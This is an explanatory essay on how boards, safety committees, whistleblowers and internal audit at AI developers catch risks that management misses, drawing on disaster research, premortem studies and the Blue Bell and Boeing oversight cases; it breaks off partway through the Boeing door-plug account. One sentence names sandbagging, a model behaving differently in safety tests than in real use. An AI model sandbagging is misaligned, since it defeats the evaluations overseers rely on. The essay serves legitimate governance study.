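# How boards, safety committees and whistleblowers at AI developers detect risks that management misses

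## How news of a risk reaches a board

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees how managers run the company. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that oversight extends to dangers to the public, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or breaks into other people's computers. A board can usually hold back a product or dismiss the chief executive, but its members mostly lack first-hand knowledge. A typical outside director has another job, attends a handful of meetings a year and prepares by reading papers that the company's managers wrote.

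Managers judge whether a system is safe using a risk model, which is a list of dangers with thresholds, tests and metrics for each. If a danger is missing from the model, managers have nothing to tell the board about it, and directors can read an accurate report without learning that the danger exists.

### Who tells the directors

An independent director is a board member who is not a manager of the company and has no tie to it that would compromise her judgement. A committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 shows why people care about independence. It had four directors, one of them the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five employees, including the heads of the preparedness, safety systems and security teams (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes, so several members would have been judging their own work. Fortune (2024) reported that by September OpenAI had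 handed the job to a committee of independent directors. But a director with no ties to the company also has no colleagues there who might mention a problem informally.

OpenAI now has the best-known board safety committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee safety. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the Foundation says its remit covers safety and security across all of OpenAI. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the for-profit company's board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he may observe all of that board's meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions. This access is useful, but it covers only what someone has already sent to the board.

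An internal safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is a body of employees that reviews risks and advises management. According to OpenAI's (2025) update for that year's AI summit in Paris, the group makes recommendations to leadership, while the directors' committee can delay a release. The employees are much closer to the models and more likely to spot problems, but they work for the people they advise, who can reject the advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses looser wording, stating that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the directors' committee.

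A board can also learn of risks from internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks its risk controls and reports to the board independently of senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places this unit in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The staff who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, help and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, take no part in core operations and tell the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Schuett argues that such a unit would give directors of AI companies a more accurate picture of the level of risk, and that whistleblowers could use it as a point of contact. He concedes that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the individual auditors can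 recognise bad practice.

A whistleblower channel is a route for reporting a concern outside the normal line of management, either inside the company or to an authority. Under Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Anthropic also promised a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to one or more directors. Without such an exception, those reports would go to the officer, who would have the most reason to bury them.

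The table lists the main bodies at four developers. The entries for Anthropic and Meta come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers the published safety policies of twelve companies. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy covered in that paper. The entries for Google DeepMind come from Google's annual responsibility update (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

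| Company | Directors or trustees with a part in safety | Internal safety group or officer | Staff reporting route in the safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation board | Safety Advisory Group | Raising Concerns Policy |
| Anthropic | Board of directors; Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board | Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous reports to that officer, with a way to reach directors |
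| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council, which mixes Google's senior managers with directors of its parent, Alphabet | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council; Launch Review forum, which approves model releases | Little or nothing in the version that Stelling and colleagues read |
| Meta | No board risk committee in the policy | A leadership team | Little or nothing in the policy |

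An empty cell here is weak evidence about what the company does. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, and they note that a firm may do more or less in practice than it publishes.

### What the tests can miss

The large developers publish much of management's risk model in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough for a reader to trace the whole process.

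OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. Before a release, staff run automated tests that measure the capability indirectly and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts or laboratory work. If the model has crossed a threshold, another report covers the safeguards, and the group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the directors' committee oversees the decision.

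This procedure depends on what is on the list, and OpenAI sets five conditions for inclusion. The danger must be plausible, measurable and severe, where severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not already bring it about without frontier AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability condition is a problem because it requires a test that closely tracks the potential for harm, and nobody has written one for the dangers people understand least. OpenAI keeps a secondary list of capabilities that don't meet the conditions but deserve research. It includes sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, and nuclear and radiological threats, because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside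 a classified setting.

OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its framework's list in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. A model could therefore become far better at manipulating people and still pass every test in the framework, even if the tests worked properly. Staff would measure biology, hacking and self-improvement, find nothing alarming, and truthfully report that to their superiors.

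OpenAI has since narrowed this gap on paper. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* itself is also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI still works from a list of risks chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes much the same approach, identifying capability levels at which models could pose severe risks. Its April 2026 version added a lower set of levels in certain domains, which Google DeepMind (2025), in a later addition to its announcement of the policy, presented as a way to catch less extreme risks sooner. Lower thresholds give earlier warning of dangers the company already tests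 for, but not of those it has never considered.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had a written procedure for finding dangers that are not already on their lists, and none scored above 10%. Meta did better on a related question, how it would look for new risks once a model is in use. It describes periodic workshops on how its models might cause harm and allows for adding new areas of risk, but does not say how often the workshops take place.

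### Listed, seen or unseen

A danger can escape directors in three quite different ways, and it would be a mistake to expect the same response to each.

Sometimes a company has already identified a risk but doesn't know how large it is. OpenAI had a Critical threshold for cybersecurity well before it built its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* recounts that the company first judged that Astra might reach the threshold, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and concluded on 1 September 2026 that it did. Directors can do a good deal in a case like this with the papers they ordinarily receive. They can ask how close the score is to the threshold, how wrong the test might be and who outside the team has checked it, and they can delay a release until they get answers.

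In other cases, an employee or contractor has seen signs of a danger that management has not recognised. For example, at a company that tests its models only for weapons and hacking risks, a contractor who reads chat transcripts might notice that a model is talking lonely users into handing over their savings. Directors can reasonably provide ways for this information to reach them, such as a channel that avoids the contractor's manager, protection from retaliation, an internal auditor, or occasional conversations with staff without executives present.

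The wording of existing policies may not help this contractor much. OpenAI invites employees to raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the framework is implemented, and Anthropic's 2025 policy offered anonymous reporting of noncompliance. A danger that a policy does not mention is hard to describe as a breach of it. The contractor could still write to someone, but would have to guess whether the report was welcome.

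Finally, nobody can warn the board about risks that nobody has seen, often called unknown unknowns. Directors can still insist that somebody searches for them without a fixed list, for example through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a system and report whatever they find. They can also ask what staff do with weak signals, the early and ambiguous signs that existing tests do not count as important. It would be harsh to blame directors just for not knowing about an unseen danger, but fair to blame them if nobody at the company had the job of looking.

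A risk is unrecognised if it is missing from management's risk model. An employee may still have seen it, in which case a warning already exists, but there is no warning yet of a risk that nobody has seen.

### Noticed, reported, understood, acted on

Before a warning sign can change anything, someone has to notice it. Someone then has to escalate it, which means reporting it to people with the authority to respond. Those people have to understand what it means and act.

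Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses build up. Suppose that a technical team notices 80% of the signs of a certain danger. Its manager passes half of those on to the board. The directors grasp the importance of half of what they receive, and they act on half of what they grasp. The chance that any one sign leads to action is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

or one in ten, although nobody along the way did worse than a coin toss. The sum also indicates where improvement pays. If the team noticed every sign, the result would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. If the manager passed on everything the team noticed, it would double to 20%. And for a risk that nobody has seen, the first number is zero, so the result is zero however good the reporting, the directors and their resolve.

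Outside assessors could also examine the same system and report directly to the directors, with the same four probabilities. If the two routes are independent at every step, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19% of signs lead to action. This figure is somewhat high, because both routes end with the same directors. If the directors would respond in the same way whoever told them about the danger, the assessors help only with noticing and reporting. Each route then delivers the news with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and at least one does so with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The directors understand and act in a quarter of those cases, so 16% of signs lead to action.

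Adding a second technical team that reports to the same manager raises the chance that at least one team notices the sign from 0.8 to 0.96. But the manager makes a single judgement about whether this sort of sign deserves the board's time, and that judgement applies to both teams. The chance that the news reaches the board is therefore 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, an increase of two percentage points, compared with between six and nine from adding the assessors.

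Two routes can fail together without sharing a manager. Outside assessors who run the company's tests from the company's list of dangers would miss the same unlisted dangers as its staff, even if they reported straight to the directors. The terms of outside reviews therefore matter. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would work with its internal models and systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce's assignment fits that hope most directly, because it will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, so part of its work goes first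 to people inside the ordinary chain of management.

The arithmetic so far includes only true warnings, but every new route also brings false alarms to directors who have only a few days a year to deal with them. Suppose the extra reports halved the directors' chance of understanding any one report, from 0.5 to 0.25. Each route would then lead to action 5% of the time, and two fully independent routes together would lead to action just under 10% of the time, slightly less often than the single route did alone.

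## What governance theory says about looking for unlisted risks

Long before frontier safety frameworks existed, economists and sociologists were studying why organisations fail to see dangers that their plans leave out. They disagree about where warnings get lost, and therefore about where a board should look.

### Where a warning gets lost

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk from uncertainty. People can work out the odds of a risk, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as a fire insurer does. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unlike earlier ones for anyone to count similar cases, so any estimate is somebody's judgement. A board whose papers consist of probabilities and thresholds will tend to miss dangers of this sort, and OpenAI's rule that a danger must be measurable to join its main list has the same effect.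 Knight did not expect better calculation to help. He thought control in a large business consists mostly of choosing who will exercise it. For directors, that means asking who made an estimate and how good that person's earlier ones were.

Most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had planning systems, as Igor Ansoff, a founder of the academic study of corporate strategy, pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975). Planners wanted precise information, which came too late. Ansoff described knowledge of a threat as growing in stages, from a vague sense that something is wrong, through its source and its shape, to a clear idea of how to respond and what would result. He recommended responding in stages too. A firm watches more closely and checks its own weak points while the threat is vague, keeps its options open as the threat becomes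 clearer, and pays for expensive action only once it knows what it faces.

A board will usually miss a threat in its early stages, because managers like to bring directors a defined problem with a proposed solution. Quarterly risk reviews make this worse. They follow the periodic approach that *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) compared with a system that responds to signals as they arrive. The main difficulty may come after someone notices a signal, though. According to *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023), many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they have poor ways of amplifying them.

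In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Barry Turner (1976) used public inquiries into three disasters to study the warning signs that came before them. One of the disasters was the 1966 slide of a coal waste tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, which killed 144 people, 116 of them children. A council engineer had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger the tip posed to the school. Turner found that institutions held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and neglected complaints from outsiders. He also found that a well-defined problem could act as a decoy, drawing people's attention away from a worse one that was harder to define. Even excellent tests for biological weapons could become a decoy at an AI company.

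In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner called the years before a disaster its incubation period, during which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard pile up without changing those beliefs. The essay *Disaster Incubation* notes that people may know about these events but neglect them or feel that nothing can be done. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of teaching slides on a later edition, defines disaster as the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. If Turner is right, a board can check that every precaution is in place and still learn little about the danger. It would do better to ask what assumptions the precautions depend on, and to read complaints from outsiders whom the company regards as uninformed.

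The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that even careful people can get used to a warning. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage them, but this had happened on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers followed the rules, analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and classed the problem as an acceptable risk, so similar damage on the next flight looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that a group comes to accept what its own standards once ruled out. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F, but they could not prove that cold had caused the damage, and their managers overruled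 them.

A board would struggle to notice this drift, because every report it receives is accurate by the current standard. Vaughan doubted that replacing individuals would help when nobody had broken the rules, and wanted organisations to change their structure and culture instead. An easy first step for directors of an AI company is to ask for a single page listing every threshold, test or safeguard the company has relaxed since its first safety policy, with the reason given at the time.

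Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) describes high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Their staff treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. Leaders keep track of front-line work as it happens, everyone practises recovering from surprises, and in a crisis whoever knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. On this account, boards miss risks behind a good safety record because success makes people less watchful and tidy summaries omit details that don't fit. The advice is hard to test because Weick and Sutcliffe drew it from organisations that had done well, and some that did badly may have had the same habits. Carrier crews also launch aircraft thousands of times a year, but an AI developer releases only a few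 major models, so it gets far less practice.

### Starting from the failure

The best-known practical method is the premortem, described by Klein (2007) in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader briefs a team on a plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. For several minutes, team members independently write down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention because it might be impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

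In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. A member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem got the member and the developers to share what they already knew, which is valuable but easier than finding a danger that nobody has seen.

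In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. Collins explains in *The premortem* that the first group came up with about 30% more reasons for the event, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites the experiment as evidence that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but its results don't support the word "correctly".

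Collins describes a later experiment in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed, as in a premortem, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Lower confidence is only useful if the plan is flawed. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more informative for a board, because it tested how well teams found risks. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams trained in ordinary brainstorming and the others in the premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the answers blind. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at naming the surprises that planners had missed in the real case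 on which the scenario was based.

This is the best evidence that premortems can turn up unlisted risks, but unlike a company's staff, who have a stake in its product, these engineers had no stake in the torpedo.

The premortem's advantage looks smaller when it is compared with other structured methods. *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) tested 52 army cadets on six field exercises, and teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less when they used a premortem. But compared with a method that asks people to imagine the worst case, the premortem produced no significant difference in the number of reasons among 72 participants and more reasons among another 82. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) studied 43 students and found no significant difference in confidence between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. The study did not test the quality of ideas, but if that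 is also similar, employees could write their lists alone and send them to a director.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies covering 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not change whether they acted to improve their results.

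### A premortem on an invented release

Suppose an AI company is about to replace its main model, Wren 3, with Wren 4. The new model has passed every test for weapons, hacking and self-improvement, and all customers will switch on the same night. Eight people meet, including the release manager, several engineers, a lawyer and a support agent who answers customers' emails. The leader asks them to imagine that six months have passed and the company has withdrawn Wren 4 after a disaster that none of its tests covered. They have five minutes to write down what happened.

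As Gandhi's results would suggest, most of them blame outsiders, such as a criminal who got around the safeguards or a regulator who overreacted. The support agent writes that small waterworks have been asking Wren how much chlorine to add, and that Wren 4 got it wrong.

The group works backwards from the imagined outbreak. Thousands of people fell ill because dozens of waterworks added too little chlorine in the same week. The waterworks all made the same mistake because they used the same model, Wren 3, and had switched to it at the same time. Nobody caught the mistake because the operators had stopped checking Wren 3's calculations after it had been right for a year. The company didn't know how the waterworks used Wren because they bought it through a reseller and nobody recorded what they used it for.

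Somebody should test Wren 4 on chlorine doses, but the rest of the chain would turn an error about medicines or crane loads into a disaster just as easily. A director could therefore ask management which customers would fail to notice if Wren 4 were wrong where Wren 3 was right, and how it knows. Management can't answer that from the test results. If it has no answer, the director can ask for a release in stages, so that a few customers run into an error before everyone depends on the new model.

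A premortem starts with a plan and looks for ways it could go wrong, whereas reverse stress testing starts with the failure of the whole company. British financial regulators required banks and insurers to do this after the 2008 crisis. The firm first defines the point at which its business could no longer continue, for example because customers and lenders refuse to deal with it. It then searches for events that could cause this, judges how likely they are and changes its plans if the danger is too great. An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a specified recession, so a bank can pass even if a recession that nobody specified would ruin it.

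An AI developer might imagine that a government has ordered it to shut down all its models, then ask what could have led to the order. Some of the answers would probably have nothing to do with the capabilities in its safety framework. The case for the method is based on this reasoning and on experience in banking, rather than on experiments like the one with the torpedo.

### Arranged and genuine disagreement

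A board can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. It picks someone before the meeting, gives her the same papers as everyone else and enough time to study them, and hears her strongest case before anyone states a preference. It then requires an answer to each of her points and gives the role to someone else next time, so that colleagues don't come to see one person as a habitual pessimist.

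Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing plans, over relying on an expert alone. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

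*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports the experiment closest to a board's situation, in which each group member held information that the others lacked. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart note more generally that disagreement quickly stops helping as conflict intensifies.

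Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an appointed critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. In some groups, one person argued for a much higher award than the rest. Some participants believed this person meant it, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical and preprogrammed. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had heard the devil's advocate had mainly thought of further support for their original view. A follow-up by Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) measured the solutions that people produced, and the genuine dissenter did better than three versions of the devil's advocate. Nemeth's explanation,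 in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because he compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. A board should therefore look first for people who really oppose a decision. Before approving a release, directors could ask which employees advised against it and invite one of them to speak, appointing a devil's advocate only if there is nobody to invite.

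### Near misses and conversations with staff

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, perhaps because of luck or because the last safeguard held. To review one, a company first needs staff to report it without fear of punishment. Someone outside the team then establishes what happened, asks which safeguards failed and what would have followed if the last one had failed too, and looks for the same weakness elsewhere. The board gets the result and later checks that managers made the changes. NASA has run a reporting system like this for American aviation since 1976. It collects confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the aviation regulator, and removes names before sharing what it learns.

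The review matters because a good result reassures people too easily. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed that people rate the same decision as better when it turns out well, even when the decision-maker had the same information. Engineers made this mistake with the O-rings. A damaged seal that held could be seen as a warning or as proof of a safety margin, and they came to treat it as proof.

Directors can also talk to employees below senior management. They should choose some of these employees themselves, meet them without executives present and ask open questions, such as what worries them that isn't in any report. They can then compare the answers with the board papers and raise any differences with management without naming their sources. Since 2018, Britain's corporate governance code has recommended that boards set up a formal way to hear from the workforce, such as an employee panel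 or an outside director assigned to the task.

Franklin Roosevelt did something similar as president. According to the endnotes to the Heath Brothers' *Decisive* (2013), he learned from the mail and asked visitors about matters outside their jurisdiction, and one aide who brought him news found that he already knew it. A part-time director has far less time and standing than a president. She may also mistake one unhappy employee's private quarrel for a danger, so it helps to speak to several people before drawing a conclusion.

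### Hindsight, cost and shared blind spots

People who write about disasters know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave readers descriptions of events and told some of them an outcome. Those readers judged that outcome more likely and changed their minds about which facts were relevant, even when the outcome was false. They were largely unaware of this, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. The objection applies most strongly to Turner's work, since he began with inquiries into disasters. The letter about the school at Aberfan now seems impossible to ignore, but officials also receive letters about dangers that come to nothing.

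The best way to guard against hindsight bias is to record warning signs before the outcome is known. A company can log each anomaly with the date and an estimate of the chance that it matters, and keep the entries that turn out to be harmless. After a couple of years, directors can count how many signals of each kind turned out to matter. A premortem makes use of hindsight by asking people to pretend they already know the outcome, which helps them think of causes while there is still time to change the plan.

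A company also lacks the time to investigate every anomaly fully. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who wrote for the Atlantic Council about using premortems on American defence plans, warn that participants can water down a plan or drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Ansoff's staged response solves much of this problem. Suppose staff log 200 anomalies a year, two of which matter, and a full investigation takes 15 working days. Investigating everything would take 3,000 days. Spending half a day on each and then fully investigating 20 would take 100 + 300 = 400 days, about 13% of the time. If the first look has a 75% chance of picking out each real danger, the company would catch 1.5 of the two on average.

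But those savings depend on who looks first. A person who shares management's risk model will tend to discard anomalies that don't fit it, and so will a release team that runs its own premortem. Outsiders help with this. Miller led an external red team, a group whose job is to challenge plans, through about two dozen reviews of military concepts. He reports that the premortem always taught the team and the sponsors something new, though he is assessing his own method, so his report deserves some caution.

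Miller and Rosenblum also prefer to run premortems quietly and without a written record, because a leak could undermine support for a strategy. Managers at an AI company might like this for similar reasons, but it would leave directors with nothing to read. It is safer for someone outside the project to run the exercise and send the individual lists, including those from contractors and support staff, to a director unedited. Even then, participants can list only the dangers they can imagine. Open-ended testing of the model does not have this limit, because testers who use it for weeks may run into behaviour that none of them would have thought to list.

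## Blue Bell and Boeing: what courts require of directors, and what a safety committee changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's judges decide what company law expects of their directors. Since 1996 those judges have expected directors to make a real effort to find out what is going wrong at their companies. The two best-known cases testing that duty involve Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, and Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer.

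### The duty to have a reporting system

Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million over charges that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients, and stockholders sued its directors for not stopping the practice. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement in 1996 and explained directors' duties in his opinion. They should judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is good enough to bring "appropriate information" to the board's attention "in a timely manner". They could decide how detailed the system should be. Allen thought that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

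In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and described two ways to breach the duty. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The second kind of breach includes ignoring a red flag, a warning clear enough that directors who know of it must respond. In either case, a stockholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors did not try, not merely that they did badly. The bank in the case had paid $50 million after employees broke a law against money laundering, but its directors won because they had put considerable resources into compliance.

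A Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes a bad-faith failure of oversight.

The duty is much weaker for ordinary business risk. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and stockholders argued that its directors had missed clear signs of trouble in the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in 2009. The bank had procedures for monitoring risk, and he did not want judges deciding afterwards that a board should have predicted a crash.

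In 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in a case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders had accused the company's former global head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. Laster reasoned that officers must gather information about their own areas and report red flags to their superiors or the board. He later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. His ruling on officers matters because managers often know about a danger long before directors do, as they did at Blue Bell.

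### What Blue Bell's directors never heard

In April 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States, recalled all its products because of listeria, a bacterium that can kill people who eat contaminated food. Three people died. The company shut its plants, laid off over a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it took new investment on terms that diluted its stockholders' shares. One stockholder sued, and Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, allowed the case to go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). A judge at that stage has to accept the stockholder's account as true, although much of it came from the company's own minutes.

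Blue Bell's managers had years of warnings. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors found problems at all three of the company's plants, including condensation dripping into cartons, torn ingredient containers and a spider's web near the ingredients. The federal food regulator told the chief executive, Paul Kruse, about the first drip in July 2009, and he replied that the company took condensation seriously. Inspectors found it dripping at the same plant ten months later. The company's own tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

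| When | What managers knew | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory found signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant twice in five days | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results for coliform bacteria far above the legal limit | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
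| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13–21 February 2015 | Texas health officials found listeria in Blue Bell samples, and swabs at the Texas plant were positive | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on 19 February |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall had begun two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem, with the response left to management |
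| 25 March 2015 | Health officials suspected a link to infections in Kansas, and the recall had grown | A resolution supporting the chief executive, management and employees |

Blue Bell's management already recognized listeria as a risk, and the company's tests for it worked. Managers learned of the danger repeatedly but told the directors almost none of what they knew. The directors heard about food safety once before the recall, and then only the good news about the audit.

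A lower court had dismissed the case because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and auditor, and managers who reported regularly on operations. It thought the stockholder's real complaint was about how well the system worked, which the law does not allow as a claim. Strine replied that this was management's system and that the board had none of its own. The board had no food safety committee, no rule that managers must report on the subject and no regular time set aside to discuss it. Food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and a board that made no effort to stay informed about such a risk had not acted in good faith.

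An AI developer's safety framework could have the same weakness as Blue Bell's manual. Staff might run every test on schedule and send the results to an internal safety group, but that would not amount to board oversight if nobody had to report them to the directors.

The ruling also considered how personal ties affect a director's independence. The stockholder had to show that directors with at least eight of the board's 15 votes could not fairly decide whether to sue Kruse, and the lower court had counted only seven. The eighth vote belonged to W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had opposed letting Kruse remain both chairman and chief executive. But Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant and promoted him, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Strine thought it much easier to vote against a friend than to sue one.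 Considering such ties is also useful at AI companies, where directors may have old ties to the founders as investors, colleagues or friends.

Blue Bell's directors settled for $60 million in 2020, so no trial ever tested the allegations.

### Boeing before and after the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

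Some people at Boeing had seen parts of the danger. A congressional investigation found that an engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He wrote to the chief executive after the first crash, and to the board a few weeks before the second. His warning was about the factory rather than MCAS, so he did not predict the crashes, but it reached the directors only eight months after he had raised it with his own managers.

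In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the stockholders' oversight claims proceed on both grounds in *Stone*. On the facts alleged, Boeing's directors had set up no reporting system for safety. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and did not require managers to report on it, so managers raised it when they chose to. The stockholders also accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and in February 2019 they put off an internal investigation. They had turned "a blind eye to a red flag representing airplane safety problems", according to Zurn's opinion, as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

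The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsman to hear concerns from employees who did certification work.

The board made its main change in August 2019, two years before Zurn's ruling, when it created an Aerospace Safety Committee of directors to oversee the safe design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's aircraft. It also backed a new internal safety organisation that would report to both senior management and the committee. On paper, these changes supplied nearly everything that Zurn later found missing.

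### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and no one was in the two seats nearest the hole.

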